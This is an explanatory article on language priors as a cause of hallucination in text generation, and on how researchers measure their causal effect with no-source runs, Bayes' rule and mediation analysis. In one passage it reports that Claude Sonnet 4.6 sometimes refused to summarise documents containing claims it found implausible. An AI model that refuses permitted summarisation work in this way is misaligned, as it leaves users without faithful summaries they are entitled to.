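# Language priors as a cause of hallucination, and how their causal effect is measured

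## Generating text from a source, and what a language prior is

A language model is a program that generates text, often from a source that someone supplies, such as a report to summarise, a letter to translate or a photograph to describe. The output is supposed to be based on the source, but models often add details that the source does not support, which researchers call hallucination. One explanation is the language prior, which is what a model would tend to write, because of its training, if it had only the words so far and not the source. For example, a model summarising an article about a minister might give the minister's age, even if the article doesn't, because articles of that kind usually do.

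Researchers have mostly tested whether the prior causes such additions by removing the source and seeing how the model's predictions change.

### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities) and adds it to the text, and then the computation starts over with a text one token longer. Each step computes

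P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the next token, x is the source and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the probability of the whole output. Two things stand to the right of the bar, the source and the words so far, and sometimes the words so far are enough to settle the next token.

In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) gave BART, a summarisation model, a news article about a rally in the London mayoral race. In BART's summary, David Cameron urged Londoners to vote Conservative in the mayoral election and called Labour's Sadiq Khan "Jeremy Corbyn's man". For each word of the summary, Xu and Durrett compared the full model, which had the article, with a plain language model that had only the summary's preceding words.

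| Next word | Probability without the article | Probability with the article |
|---|---|---|
| (David) Cameron | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| (vote) for | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| mayoral | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| (Sadiq) Khan | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Predicting "Cameron" requires the article, while "for" follows from grammar. "Khan" is a name, and so a content word, but the article makes no difference to its prediction because the plain language model already gave it a probability close to 1 after "Labour's Sadiq". It is also correct, since the article mentions Khan. A word that the prior could have supplied without the article is therefore not necessarily an error, and most such words are correct.

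BART is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder network turns the source into numerical representations. Its decoder network writes the summary one token at a time, using both those representations and the tokens already written. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, describe the decoder as a language model in its own right, which learns its prior from the training corpus and uses it to turn the encoded source into fluent prose. Because the source enters only through the encoder, a researcher can give the encoder nothing without changing the decoder or the tokens already written.

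Most of today's chat models are decoder-only, meaning that a single network predicts the next token in one sequence containing the instruction, the source and the output so far. The formula doesn't change, but x is now an earlier part of the same sequence. To remove x, a researcher deletes or masks the passage in the prompt and keeps everything else, including the instruction to summarise. Given that prompt, a chat model would probably generate a request for the missing passage. In a no-source run, the researcher therefore feeds in the existing output one token at a time, instead of having the model generate a new output, and records the probability that the model assigns to each token.

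### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The model learns these probabilities in training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it gets better at predicting withheld parts of a very large body of text. For a decoder-only model, the withheld part is always the next token. BART instead learned to restore passages that its developers had damaged. At this stage, nothing in the training marks one text as the source for another. The model learns grammar, idiom, which names go together, and a great deal about the world, all as patterns of what tends to follow what.

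Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. For a summariser like BART, the examples are articles paired with summaries. Chat models go through a longer sequence, usually called post-training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) follows open models through three stages of it. Supervised fine-tuning trains on model answers. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model for answers that a program can check. Each of these stages changes what the model would write without a source, so a single language prior is hard to identify for a current system.

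### Three things that go by the name

The phrase "language prior" was common in visual question answering before it spread to summarisation. In visual question answering, the source is an image and the model answers a question about it. Researchers found that models could score well while making little use of the image, because many questions in the training data usually had the same answer. If nearly every banana in the data is yellow, a model can answer "yellow" from the question alone, and it will be wrong when the banana is green. The language prior was this learned link from question to answer, and the obvious way to test for it was to withhold the image.

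In text generation at least three things now share the name.

The first is the pretrained model's prediction with no source, shown in the middle column of the table above. It reflects general text, since the model has not yet been trained to summarise.

The second is the prediction that the task-tuned model, here the summariser, makes without a source. This model has also learned patterns from its training summaries. For example, XSum, one of the datasets that Xu and Durrett used, pairs news articles with very short summaries, and about 0.5% of its training summaries open with a stock phrase about a series of letters from African journalists. A summariser fine-tuned on XSum can produce parts of that phrase without an article, which the pretrained model would not do. Xie and colleagues mean this second kind of prediction when they estimate the prior's effect, since they remove the relevant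 content from the source and run a summarisation model on what remains.

The two can disagree badly. Given the words "Danny Welbeck was named man of the" without the article, pretrained BART gave "match" a probability of 0.99, while a version fine-tuned on news summaries gave 0.99 to "year". With the article, the fine-tuned version switched to "match". Xu and Durrett suspect that the pretrained model had memorised some of the test material. They found at least 4.46% of the dataset's test examples in a public collection of web text similar to pretraining data. Fine-tuning then apparently overwrote what the model had memorised.

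To see how often this matters, they measured the distance between the full model's probabilities and each no-source model's by adding up the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. The result runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for predictions with no overlap. On XSum, both no-source models came close to the full model for 17.6% of tokens, nearly half of which were prepositions and determiners. Neither came close for 69.6%. Only the pretrained model came close for 2.5%, and only the fine-tuned model for 2.1%. The remaining tokens fell in between. The choice of no-source model therefore makes little difference for most words, but it does matter for a small group, disproportionately names and stock phrases.

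If a no-source model reproduces the full model's prediction, the source was not needed for that prediction, but the full model may still have used it. The Welbeck article contained the words "man of the match", and the summariser may well have copied them. Xu and Durrett concede that the full model could be doing something different internally from the no-source model.

The third thing is stored knowledge about the world, such as a certain politician's party. It overlaps with the other two, since a no-source model uses it to complete "Sadiq" with "Khan". But a model may also need the source to retrieve stored knowledge. Another of Xu and Durrett's articles was about a mountain biker called Atherton who had won every race of the season. BART wrote in its summary that Atherton had won the "UCI Mountain Bike World Cup". UCI is the sport's governing body, and its name did not appear in the article.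 The model gave "UCI" a probability of 0.09 when it had only the article's second sentence, 0.16 when it had only the fifth, and 0.71 when it had both.

This result makes it hard to sort words into those from the source and those from the prior. "UCI" is not in the source, so it must come from training. Yet the model hardly predicts it until enough of the source is present, so a test that removes the source would make the word appear to come from the source. (The same summary also calls the rider Laura, though her name is Rachel.) It seems better to use "language prior" only for predictions made without the source, to say which model made them, and to call stored knowledge "stored knowledge."

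### Faithful, factual, and two ways of going wrong

Suppose a travel brochure gives the height of Mount Everest as 8,000 metres. A summary that repeats this figure is faithful, because the source supports it, but not factual, because the mountain is 8,849 metres high. A summary that changes the figure to 8,849 without noting the correction is factual but unfaithful. It misleads anyone who wants to know what the brochure claims, although readers might prefer it.

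In some jobs that second error is the serious one. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of a program that extracts notes from a medical consultation, which should record the symptoms a patient reports even where they conflict with medical knowledge. To test for this error, they built 940 pairs of documents that are identical except that one contains a claim the model would accept and the other contains the opposite claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries reported the claim faithfully for about 99% of the documents with the acceptable claim and 66.7% of those with its opposite. Some of the failures were refusals rather than altered claims. Refusal was the most common failure on documents that touched on safety, and it at least shows the reader that something is missing.

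A case like this, where the source differs from what the model's training makes likely, is a knowledge conflict. It tends to produce output that contradicts the source. Output can also be unfaithful by adding information that the source does not contain, as with "UCI". Older papers call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and additions extrinsic hallucinations. Zahraei and colleagues use "hallucination" only for invented content and treat altering content from the source as a separate failure. The wider sense, any output content that the source does not support, covers both. So does the grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), which counts a summary sentence as unfaithful if it introduces new information, contradicts the document or draws an inference the document does not support.

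Both kinds turn up in current models. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, gave the text of their own unpublished paper to five strong models and asked each to write an abstract without going beyond what the paper states. They list eight errors across the five abstracts, six of which replace something in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the annotators' agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, when the paper used Krippendorff's alpha. The other two add something, such as a range of scores that Qwen3.5 reported for one test but that the paper never gives for that test. The kappa error looks like what a prior would produce, since Cohen's kappa is the better-known statistic, but the exercise didn't test whether a prior caused it.

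### How often it happens now

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues checked summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets, ranging from Chinese novels to European legal texts. They used four automatic checkers, each of which splits a summary into single claims and looks for evidence for each one. When the checkers could use only the source document as evidence, the models' average support scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. This means that, roughly, the checkers found no adequate support in the source for 20 to 28% of what the models wrote.

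Summaries by human writers also scored low on the same test, between 0.69 and 0.85. On four of the datasets the humans did better than every model, by about six points on average. On the fifth, which pairs research papers with summaries for lay readers, they did worse than all five models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to human writers adding background that is true but absent from the paper, and the human score did recover once the checkers could search the web. Errors by the checkers probably explain some of the shortfall too, because it is hard to believe that people summarising legal texts invent 15% of their claims.

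Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, publishes much lower rates. It has models summarise more than 7,700 articles under a prompt that forbids inference and the use of internal knowledge, and its own detection model then passes or fails each summary as a whole. When Vectara launched this version of its leaderboard in late 2025, the best model failed on 3.3% of articles, Gemini 3 Pro on 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each on more than 10%.

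These figures and Liu and colleagues' cannot be measuring the same thing. If each claim in a ten-claim summary had an independent one-in-four chance of lacking support, only about 6% of summaries would have no unsupported claims, yet Vectara's detector passes more than 85% of them. The models and documents differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how strict the checkers are. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, reports that both common types of automatic detector, specially trained models and general models acting as judges, still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. The true rate for strong models is more likely to lie between the two sets of numbers than at either end, and it depends heavily on the document. Vectara found more failures on long articles and on technical ones.

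## How the prior is said to produce unsupported text

The argument that a language prior causes hallucination has four steps.

1. The source lacks something that the sentence calls for, or contains it but the model reads it weakly, meaning that the source changes the model's probabilities less than it should.
2. Given the words so far, the prior makes one continuation more likely than the others.
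3. The model writes that continuation.
4. The new word joins the words so far, and later words build on it.

A language prior seems to explain part of an error reported in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020). Several models summarised a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the mayoralty. The article mentions UKIP, a rival party, only because Goldsmith hoped to attract its supporters, so "UKIP leader" looks like a misreading. "Nigel" is a likely next word because Nigel Farage led UKIP for years and his name appeared often in the news the model learned from. "Goldsmith" then comes from the article, which completes the name of a politician who doesn't exist. This explanation is only a guess, because nobody tested it by running the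 model without the article.

### Filling a gap and overriding the source

Xie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a summariser that writes "green leaves" when the source describes red maple leaves, because the phrase is so common in the training text. This error contradicts the source, whereas an invented age for a minister only adds to it. A mild preference in the prior can be enough to add a detail that isn't in the source, but the prior has to outweigh the source to produce a contradiction.

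In older news summaries, models filled gaps in the article more often than they misrepresented it. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART wrote for XSum articles. The articles supported about 68% of them. Another 30% were additions, and only 2% misrepresented something in the article. Just over half of the additions were true. For example, one article mentioned only a "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Another article marked the anniversary of a siege in Sydney, and BART wrongly placed the siege in "the Waverley cafe".

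Some of these gaps cannot be filled from the source. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) tested a method that replaces unsupported names with names from the article, and reports that it sometimes failed because the article contained no correct replacement. The paper reports that this happened most with pretrained summarisers and attributes this to priors from pretraining. Results on XSum probably overstate the share of errors that add information, because the dataset's human-written summaries often add information too. In the abstracts that Liu and colleagues collected from 2026 models, most errors were replacements.

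To show clearly that a model's prior overrode a source, researchers need to know how the model answers without that source. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models more than 1,200 factual questions, first alone and then with a document whose answer they had sometimes altered. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. It switched to 30 mg when the document gave that figure, which is correct, and to 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. But when the document gave 12 mg, GPT-4o again answered 20 mg.

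When the document was right and a model's own answer was wrong, the six models kept their own answer only 4 to 7% of the time. They made the opposite error far more often. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus followed the document in 31% of cases, GPT-4o in 61% and GPT-3.5 in 63%.

A newer benchmark, in *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026), tests gaps and conflicts separately by keeping a question fixed and varying the facts that accompany it. The needed fact is present, missing, replaced by a false one, or present alongside a false one. The paper also reports results on questions that a model answers correctly on its own. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered only 8.2% of these correctly when the prompt contained the false fact and allowed the model to use its own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12.0% correctly, though it mostly declined to answer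 instead of repeating the falsehood.

For short factual questions, then, models usually follow the source over the prior, so it is more plausible that the prior fills gaps in the source than that it overrides it. Overriding may be more common when a source makes a claim that training has made very unlikely, as Zahraei and colleagues' paired documents suggest.

### Weighing the prior against the evidence

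How strong a prior must be to win depends on how much evidence the model gets from the source. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose an article reports that a phone maker will build its next factory in France, and the summary so far reads "The phone maker will build its next factory in". Let K stand for the continuation "South Korea", F for "France", x for the article and y for the words so far. Then

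P(K | x, y) / P(F | x, y) = [P(K | y) / P(F | y)] × [P(x | K, y) / P(x | F, y)]

The left side is the odds of one continuation over the other when the model has the source. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which can be estimated by running the model without the source. The last ratio is the evidence, meaning how much better the article fits one continuation than the other.

Suppose the prior favours South Korea by 20 to 1. If the model reads the article weakly and gets evidence that favours France by only 5 to 1, the combined odds are 20 ÷ 5, or 4 to 1 for South Korea, and the summary will probably be wrong. France becomes the more likely answer only when the evidence favours it by more than 20 to 1. If the evidence favours France by 200 to 1, for example, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for France.

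| Prior odds for South Korea | Evidence for France | Odds with the source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | none (article silent) | 20 to 1 for South Korea |
| 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 4 to 1 for South Korea |
| 20 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 10 to 1 for France |
| 800 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 4 to 1 for South Korea |
| 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 for France |

The output also depends on how the software picks words. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 for "France" over "South Korea". If the software always takes the likelier continuation, it always writes "France". If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it writes "South Korea" about once in eleven times.

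A prior of 20 to 1 with evidence of 5 to 1 against it gives the same odds as a prior of 800 to 1 with evidence of 200 to 1 against it. The first model makes poor use of the article, while the second uses it well but has an extreme prior. The two models can't be distinguished from the summary or the probabilities behind it, but a no-source run would distinguish them, because it would show odds of 20 to 1 for the first and 800 to 1 for the second. That run would not show whether 20 to 1 is too strong, which depends on how often such factories are in South Korea.

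In the last row of the table, reducing the prior to 2 to 1 corrects the summary even though the model reads the article as badly as before. So if hallucinations fall when a method weakens the prior, the original fault could still have been poor reading of the source.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) treats a related problem using coin tosses. If an observer starts with a prior worth w₀ imaginary tosses and then sees n real ones, the prior's share in the estimate is w₀ / (w₀ + n). One observer has a prior worth 100 tosses, centred on 70% heads, and estimates 70% before any real tosses. Another starts with a uniform prior, worth two tosses, sees six heads in eight, and also estimates 70%. The prior's share is 100% for the first observer and 20% for the second. If ten tails follow, the first estimate falls only to 64%, but the second falls to 35%. Changing the evidence therefore helps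 show how much weight it carries, which is the idea behind experiments that swap a name in the source.

### Whether models behave like this

A network computes a single set of probabilities rather than multiplying a stored prior by stored evidence. Researchers can still describe this computation with Bayes' rule by dividing the odds of an output with the source by the odds without it, and calling the ratio the evidence.

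One of Xu and Durrett's cases shows how large that factor can be. An article described a woman who wanted to copy Kylie Jenner's pout. Without the article, the fine-tuned summariser gave a probability of 0.99 to the start of "Minogue" after "Kylie". With the article, it gave "Jenner" 0.80. From these figures, the article must have shifted the odds towards "Jenner" by a factor of several hundred. A source can therefore easily override a strong prior when it contains the exact phrase to copy.

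Some evidence suggests that the Bayesian picture describes how models actually behave. In ClashEval, the more probable a model's own answer was without the document, the less often the model followed the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models also followed a document less often when its altered answer was further from the truth. However, Wu and colleagues found that the weight a model gives a document also depends on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 followed documents less, and its own confidence made more difference, when the prompt invited reasonable judgement than when it demanded strict adherence to the text.

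*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same rule to how models learn from examples in a prompt. It uses logarithms, so the prior and the evidence are added instead of multiplied. Its formula includes a discount that makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. This discount is one precise form that weak reading could take, although examples of a task differ from facts in an article.

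### The early statements

Researchers proposed the hypothesis for image captions before testing it much on summaries. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared the objects named in machine-written captions with human labels for the images, covering 80 kinds of object. Depending on the model, 7.4 to 17.7% of captions named at least one object that was not in the image. The paper's measure, CHAIR, gives the share of captions that name an absent object and the share of all named objects that are absent. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses it.

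Rohrbach and colleagues built two comparison models to look for causes. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the caption so far. For a photograph of a plate of food, a captioning model generated "broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

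They then removed parts of one captioning model, retraining it each time. The full version mentioned an absent object in 10.8% of captions. Removing its attention mechanism, which lets a model concentrate on parts of an image, raised this to 14.2%. Also withholding the features that record where things are in the image raised it to 25.7%. The more a version hallucinated, the closer its errors were to the language model's predictions and the further they were from the image model's.

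This result is evidence for the language prior, as people often say, but it fits weak reading of the image just as well. Between the 14.2% and 25.7% results, Rohrbach and colleagues removed visual information but kept the language network's design and the training captions the same. In terms of the factory example, they weakened the evidence, and the old prior outweighed it more often. Errors resembled the language model's predictions early in training and the image model's later, as though the model had learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

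The same study has the best early evidence that later words build on an error. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioning model with a copy barred from naming absent objects. The two wrote identical words until the original named such an object, and the words that followed differed 47.3% of the time. In some captions one absent object led to another, as when a hallucinated cat led to a chair. But a differing word was not always an error. In one caption the original wrongly called an animal a cat, then correctly mentioned a frisbee that the barred copy left out.

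Maynez and colleagues stated the hypothesis most directly for summaries. They wrote that a model whose decoder gets too little information from the document "will function more as an open-ended language model" and will tend to add unsupported material. Three trained annotators judged the summaries that four systems wrote for 500 XSum articles. Depending on the system, 73 to 79% of summaries contained something that all three marked as unsupported. Additions appeared in 63 to 72% of summaries, and misrepresentations of the article in 17 to 20%.

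Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of these additions were wrong, while Cao and colleagues found that fewer than half of those in BART's summaries were. Part of the difference arises because Cao and colleagues judged names and numbers individually, while Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged whole summaries and marked one wrong if anything in it was false. BART is also a stronger model than any of the four models.

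Maynez and colleagues compared two summarization systems with nearly the same design, one started from a pretrained model and the other from random parameters. The pretrained system's summaries were fully faithful more often (26.9% against 20.7%), and it misrepresented articles less often. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which pretraining gives a model a richer prior and so makes it hallucinate more. The likeliest explanation is that pretraining also improves how well the model reads the article. Maynez and colleagues suggest something similar, that pretraining makes the model more aware of the document's subject. If so, the amount of pretraining is not a good measure of how much the prior will intrude.

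Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, was more cautious, writing that a strong language model inside the decoder can "partially" explain hallucinations. Filippova attributed them mainly to noisy training data, in which the target text contains information that is missing from the source. Filippova trained one model to write sentences from Wikipedia about people from tables of facts about them, and another model of the same design on the sentences alone. A word counted as unsupported if the model with the table failed to predict it and the model without the table gave it a higher probability. For example, if the table says that someone was a writer but not that the writer was French, the model with the table predicts "writer" after "is a". The model without the table gives "French" a small but higher probability, so "French" counts as unsupported.

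Filippova used the share of such words to label every training example with one of five levels of hallucination, retrained the model with the labels, and then requested the lowest level. Human raters judged 66% of the resulting sentences faithful, up from 51% for the ordinary model. Labels from a cruder method, which only counted words missing from the table, raised the figure to 76%. If sentences rated "mostly faithful" are included, the figures are 67% for the ordinary model, 80% with the two-model labels and 82% with the word count. So comparing runs with and without a source helps find unsupported words, but people had written these words, and finding them doesn't show that a prior caused the model's own errors.

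### What the prior usually supplies

Xu and Durrett compared BART with and without the article to measure how much of an ordinary summary a model could write without its source, which none of this early work did. They used four runs on the same summary words: the two no-source models described earlier, the summariser with part of the article, and the summariser with all of it.

Xu and Durrett plotted each token as a point on a map. The horizontal position is the distance between the full run and the pretrained no-source model, and the vertical position is the distance between the full run and the fine-tuned no-source model. The 17.6% of XSum tokens that need no source are in the lower left corner, where both distances are under 0.5. The 69.6% that need it are in the upper right, where both are above 0.5. The small group traced to pretraining is in the upper left corner, and the small group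 traced to fine-tuning is in the lower right.

Most of what the prior supplies is harmless. The lower left corner contains function words, as well as "Obama" after "Barack" and "Nations" after "United". The fine-tuning region is more suspicious because it contains recurring patterns from the dataset, such as the phrase about letters from African journalists.

In the partial runs, a single sentence from the article was enough to give the written token a probability of 0.96 or more for half of the XSum tokens. In 6% of cases, two sentences together raised the probability by at least 0.5 over what either achieved alone. In one summary that combined sentences this way, BART wrote that the rider Charlotte Dujardin was retiring, but the article said that her horse, Valegro, would retire after the Rio Olympics.

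That error depends on the source, so the map can't be used to locate hallucinations. Xu and Durrett did not mark which tokens were wrong, and there is no reason to expect the wrong ones to cluster in the lower left corner. In *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries*, Dong, Xie and colleagues (2023) call the prior a "double-edged sword" because it brings both fluency and errors, and they identify irrelevant passages in the source as a separate cause of errors. In their example, a cricket team failed to score, and an opposing player joked that the team only needed to hit a wall to get one run. The summary was about a ten-year-old boy who hit one run. The boy may have come from the prior, but the one run probably came from the joke.

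### Where false additions start

If the four-step argument is right, false additions should begin where the source gives the model little help. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this using entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ P(token) log P(token)

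Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens share it. For BART, it averaged 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported words. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 23 and 11 equally likely tokens. A weaker summariser without pretraining showed a smaller gap, 4.20 against 3.69. Van der Poel and colleagues conclude that an uncertain model may fall back on words that are frequent in general.

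The result fits the argument, but BART only scored the words of 500 summaries written by journalists. BART was uncertain at places where a human had added something, which doesn't show what it would have written there.

Cao and colleagues did examine BART's own words. For each name or number, they estimated a prior probability, using a model given only the rest of the summary, and a posterior probability, using a model given the article as well. False additions clustered near zero on both. Their average posterior was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for true additions and 0.76 for supported names. On the simple four-step account, the prior should strongly favour false additions, but it did not strongly favour most of these.

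The account can accommodate this if its second step is changed. A name can be the most likely one at 5% if hundreds of others share the remaining 95%. After "the siege at the", the prior may strongly favour a place name without strongly favouring "Waverley", and the model still has to write something. Where the prior does strongly favour one name, as with "Jean-Claude" before "Juncker", the name is often correct because the training text repeated it many times. On this reading, the prior contributes to false details mainly by making some detail likely, and weak preferences then determine which one the model writes.

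The source itself may determine which prior affects the output. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, suggest that a source's topic leads the model to produce text that is likely for that topic and neglect the source's details. Given an article about a trial, the model would then add what reports of trials usually say. Removing the article would remove the topic along with the details, so comparing outputs with and without it would suggest that the stock phrase came from the source, as with "UCI", even though the model had used only the article's topic.

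## Defining the prior's effect as a causal quantity

Running a model with and without its source gives two probabilities for each word of an output. Researchers have used definitions from causal inference to interpret the difference between these probabilities as an effect of the source or of the prior. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen if someone changed one thing and kept everything else the same.

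### Total, direct and indirect effects

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. The potential outcome Y(x) is the value that Y would take under that intervention. A patient, for example, has one potential outcome with a drug and another without it. The total effect of moving X from a reference value x* to x is the difference:

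total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill could raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly. Pregnancy is a mediator, a variable on a path between the cause and the outcome. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher has to hold the mediator fixed, and the result can depend on the value chosen.

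Another of Pearl's examples is a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is the treatment's effect with aspirin held at the level the patient would choose without treatment. That level is none, so the treatment doesn't work and the effect is zero. A controlled direct effect holds aspirin at a level the researcher picks, so it is not zero if the researcher picks a full dose. The natural indirect effect changes only the mediator, aspirin, by withholding the treatment but giving the aspirin that would have come with it. This effect is also zero if aspirin does nothing alone. The total effect is not zero, because the patient who gets the treatment also takes aspirin and is cured. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not always in other models.

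Pearl also points out that measuring natural effects generally means testing the same people both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible, but researchers can easily run the same language model both ways. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a model with fixed random numbers as a deterministic function, so any difference between two runs comes from what the researcher changed.

### Counterfactual VQA

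Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to visual question answering in *Counterfactual VQA*. In their graph, the question Q and the image V both affect a mediator M, the knowledge the model extracts from the two together, and M affects the answer A. (They call the mediator K, but K stands for the prior in the summarisation work below.) Q and V also affect A directly. The direct arrow from Q to A represents the language prior, as in the yellow bananas example.

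They built a model with a separate network for each arrow into A. One network scores the possible answers from the question alone, one from the image alone, and one from both. A formula h combines the three scores. To remove an input, they replace the score from every network that needs it with a constant, the same for every answer, which amounts to a blind guess. With a star for "removed", the effects are

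total effect = h(q, v, m) − h(q*, v*, m*)

direct effect of the question = h(q, v*, m*) − h(q*, v*, m*)

total minus direct = h(q, v, m) − h(q, v*, m*)

The system then picks the answer with the highest value of the last quantity, instead of the most probable answer. In one version, h adds the three scores, maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and takes the logarithm. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the system ranks answers by that ratio. The table shows an example with invented scores for a photograph of green bananas, with the constant set to zero.

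| Answer | Question score | Image and combined scores | Squashed, all inputs | Squashed, question only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| green | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.64 |

With all inputs, "yellow" scores higher than "green", but the image lowers the score of "yellow" and raises that of "green", so the subtraction changes the answer to "green".

Niu and colleagues tested the method on VQA-CP v2, a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test. One base model's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 55.1%. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy went from 42.9% to 90.6%. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, it rose only from 43.2% to 45.6%. On VQA v2, where training and test answers follow similar patterns, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 60.9%, because the prior helps predict the right answers there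 and the method removes some of it.

Niu and colleagues describe their result in causal terms that make it sound stronger than it is. They subtract the direct effect computed by a question-only network, which they added to the model to represent that effect. An ordinary model has no such network, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary model relies on its prior.

The graph is also an assumption. Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) drew a different one in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*. In their graph, the true answer affects both the question and the image, and the dataset writers' unobserved experience affects both questions and answers. Their system performs almost the same subtraction and reached 60.3% with the same base model. They also changed the formula that combines the scores, so the improvement doesn't show that their graph is better.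 If two incompatible graphs can lead to nearly the same calculation, the accuracy of that calculation is poor evidence for either.

### The summarisation version

Xie and colleagues applied the approach to summaries. Their graph has four variables: the fact C (the event that happened), the source document X, the language prior K and the summary Y. C and K both affect X, because a reporter needs facts and knowledge of language to write an article. X and K both affect Y, because the model uses the article and its learned language patterns to write a summary. K therefore stands for two different things, the reporter's knowledge of language and the model's learned patterns.

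Let Y(x, k) be the outcome with the source and the prior both present, and let a star again mean "removed". The total effect compares both with neither:

E_total = Y(x, k) − Y(x*, k*)

The effect of the prior compares the prior alone with neither:

E_K = Y(x*, k) − Y(x*, k*)

Subtracting this from the total leaves the effect of the source:

E_X = E_total − E_K = Y(x, k) − Y(x*, k)

A more direct way to isolate the source's effect would be to compute Y(x, k*) − Y(x*, k*), where no prior is present. Xie and colleagues call this impractical because the prior is hard to block in a summarisation model. The same parameters store the prior and process the article. The paper's derivation avoids this problem because Y(x*, k*) appears in both E_total and E_K and cancels. A researcher can compute the two remaining terms by running the model with and without the source.

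Nobody runs k*, so the method measures the source's effect and only infers the prior's. If a word has a probability of 0.80 with the source and 0.30 without it, E_X is 0.50. The 0.30 equals the prior's effect, E_K, only if the word would have a probability of zero with neither source nor prior. This is a fair approximation for a single token, since a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of 0.00002. But even then, 0.30 is the prior's effect without the source, and the model has the source when it hallucinates in a real summary.

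### When the effects do not add up

Invented values for all four combinations show why this matters.

| | Prior present | Prior absent |
|---|---|---|
| Source present | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Source absent | 0.30 | 0 |

Adding the prior raises the probability by 0.30 without the source and by 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.80, with it. Both numbers are the effect of the prior, and which one a researcher gets depends on whether the prior is added before or after the source. Likewise, the source's effect is 0.40 without the prior and 0.50 with it. The total of 0.80 consists of 0.30 from the prior alone, 0.40 from the source alone, and an interaction of 0.10 that is not attributable to either alone. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same formula for the interaction in trials of two drugs: the result with both, minus the result with each one alone, plus the result with neither.

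Xie and colleagues' E_X is 0.50 in this example, so their subtraction assigns the whole interaction to the source. Statisticians call an indirect effect that includes the interaction a "total" indirect effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) recounts that Robins and Greenland paired it with a "pure" direct effect, and the two always add up to the total effect. VanderWeele's later scheme, set out in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, reports the interaction separately, but it would need the right-hand column of the table.

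For a real summariser, that column is missing. If a researcher knows only the 0.80 and 0.30, the value for source without prior could be anything from 0 to 1, so the prior's effect with the source present could be anything from −0.20 to 0.80.

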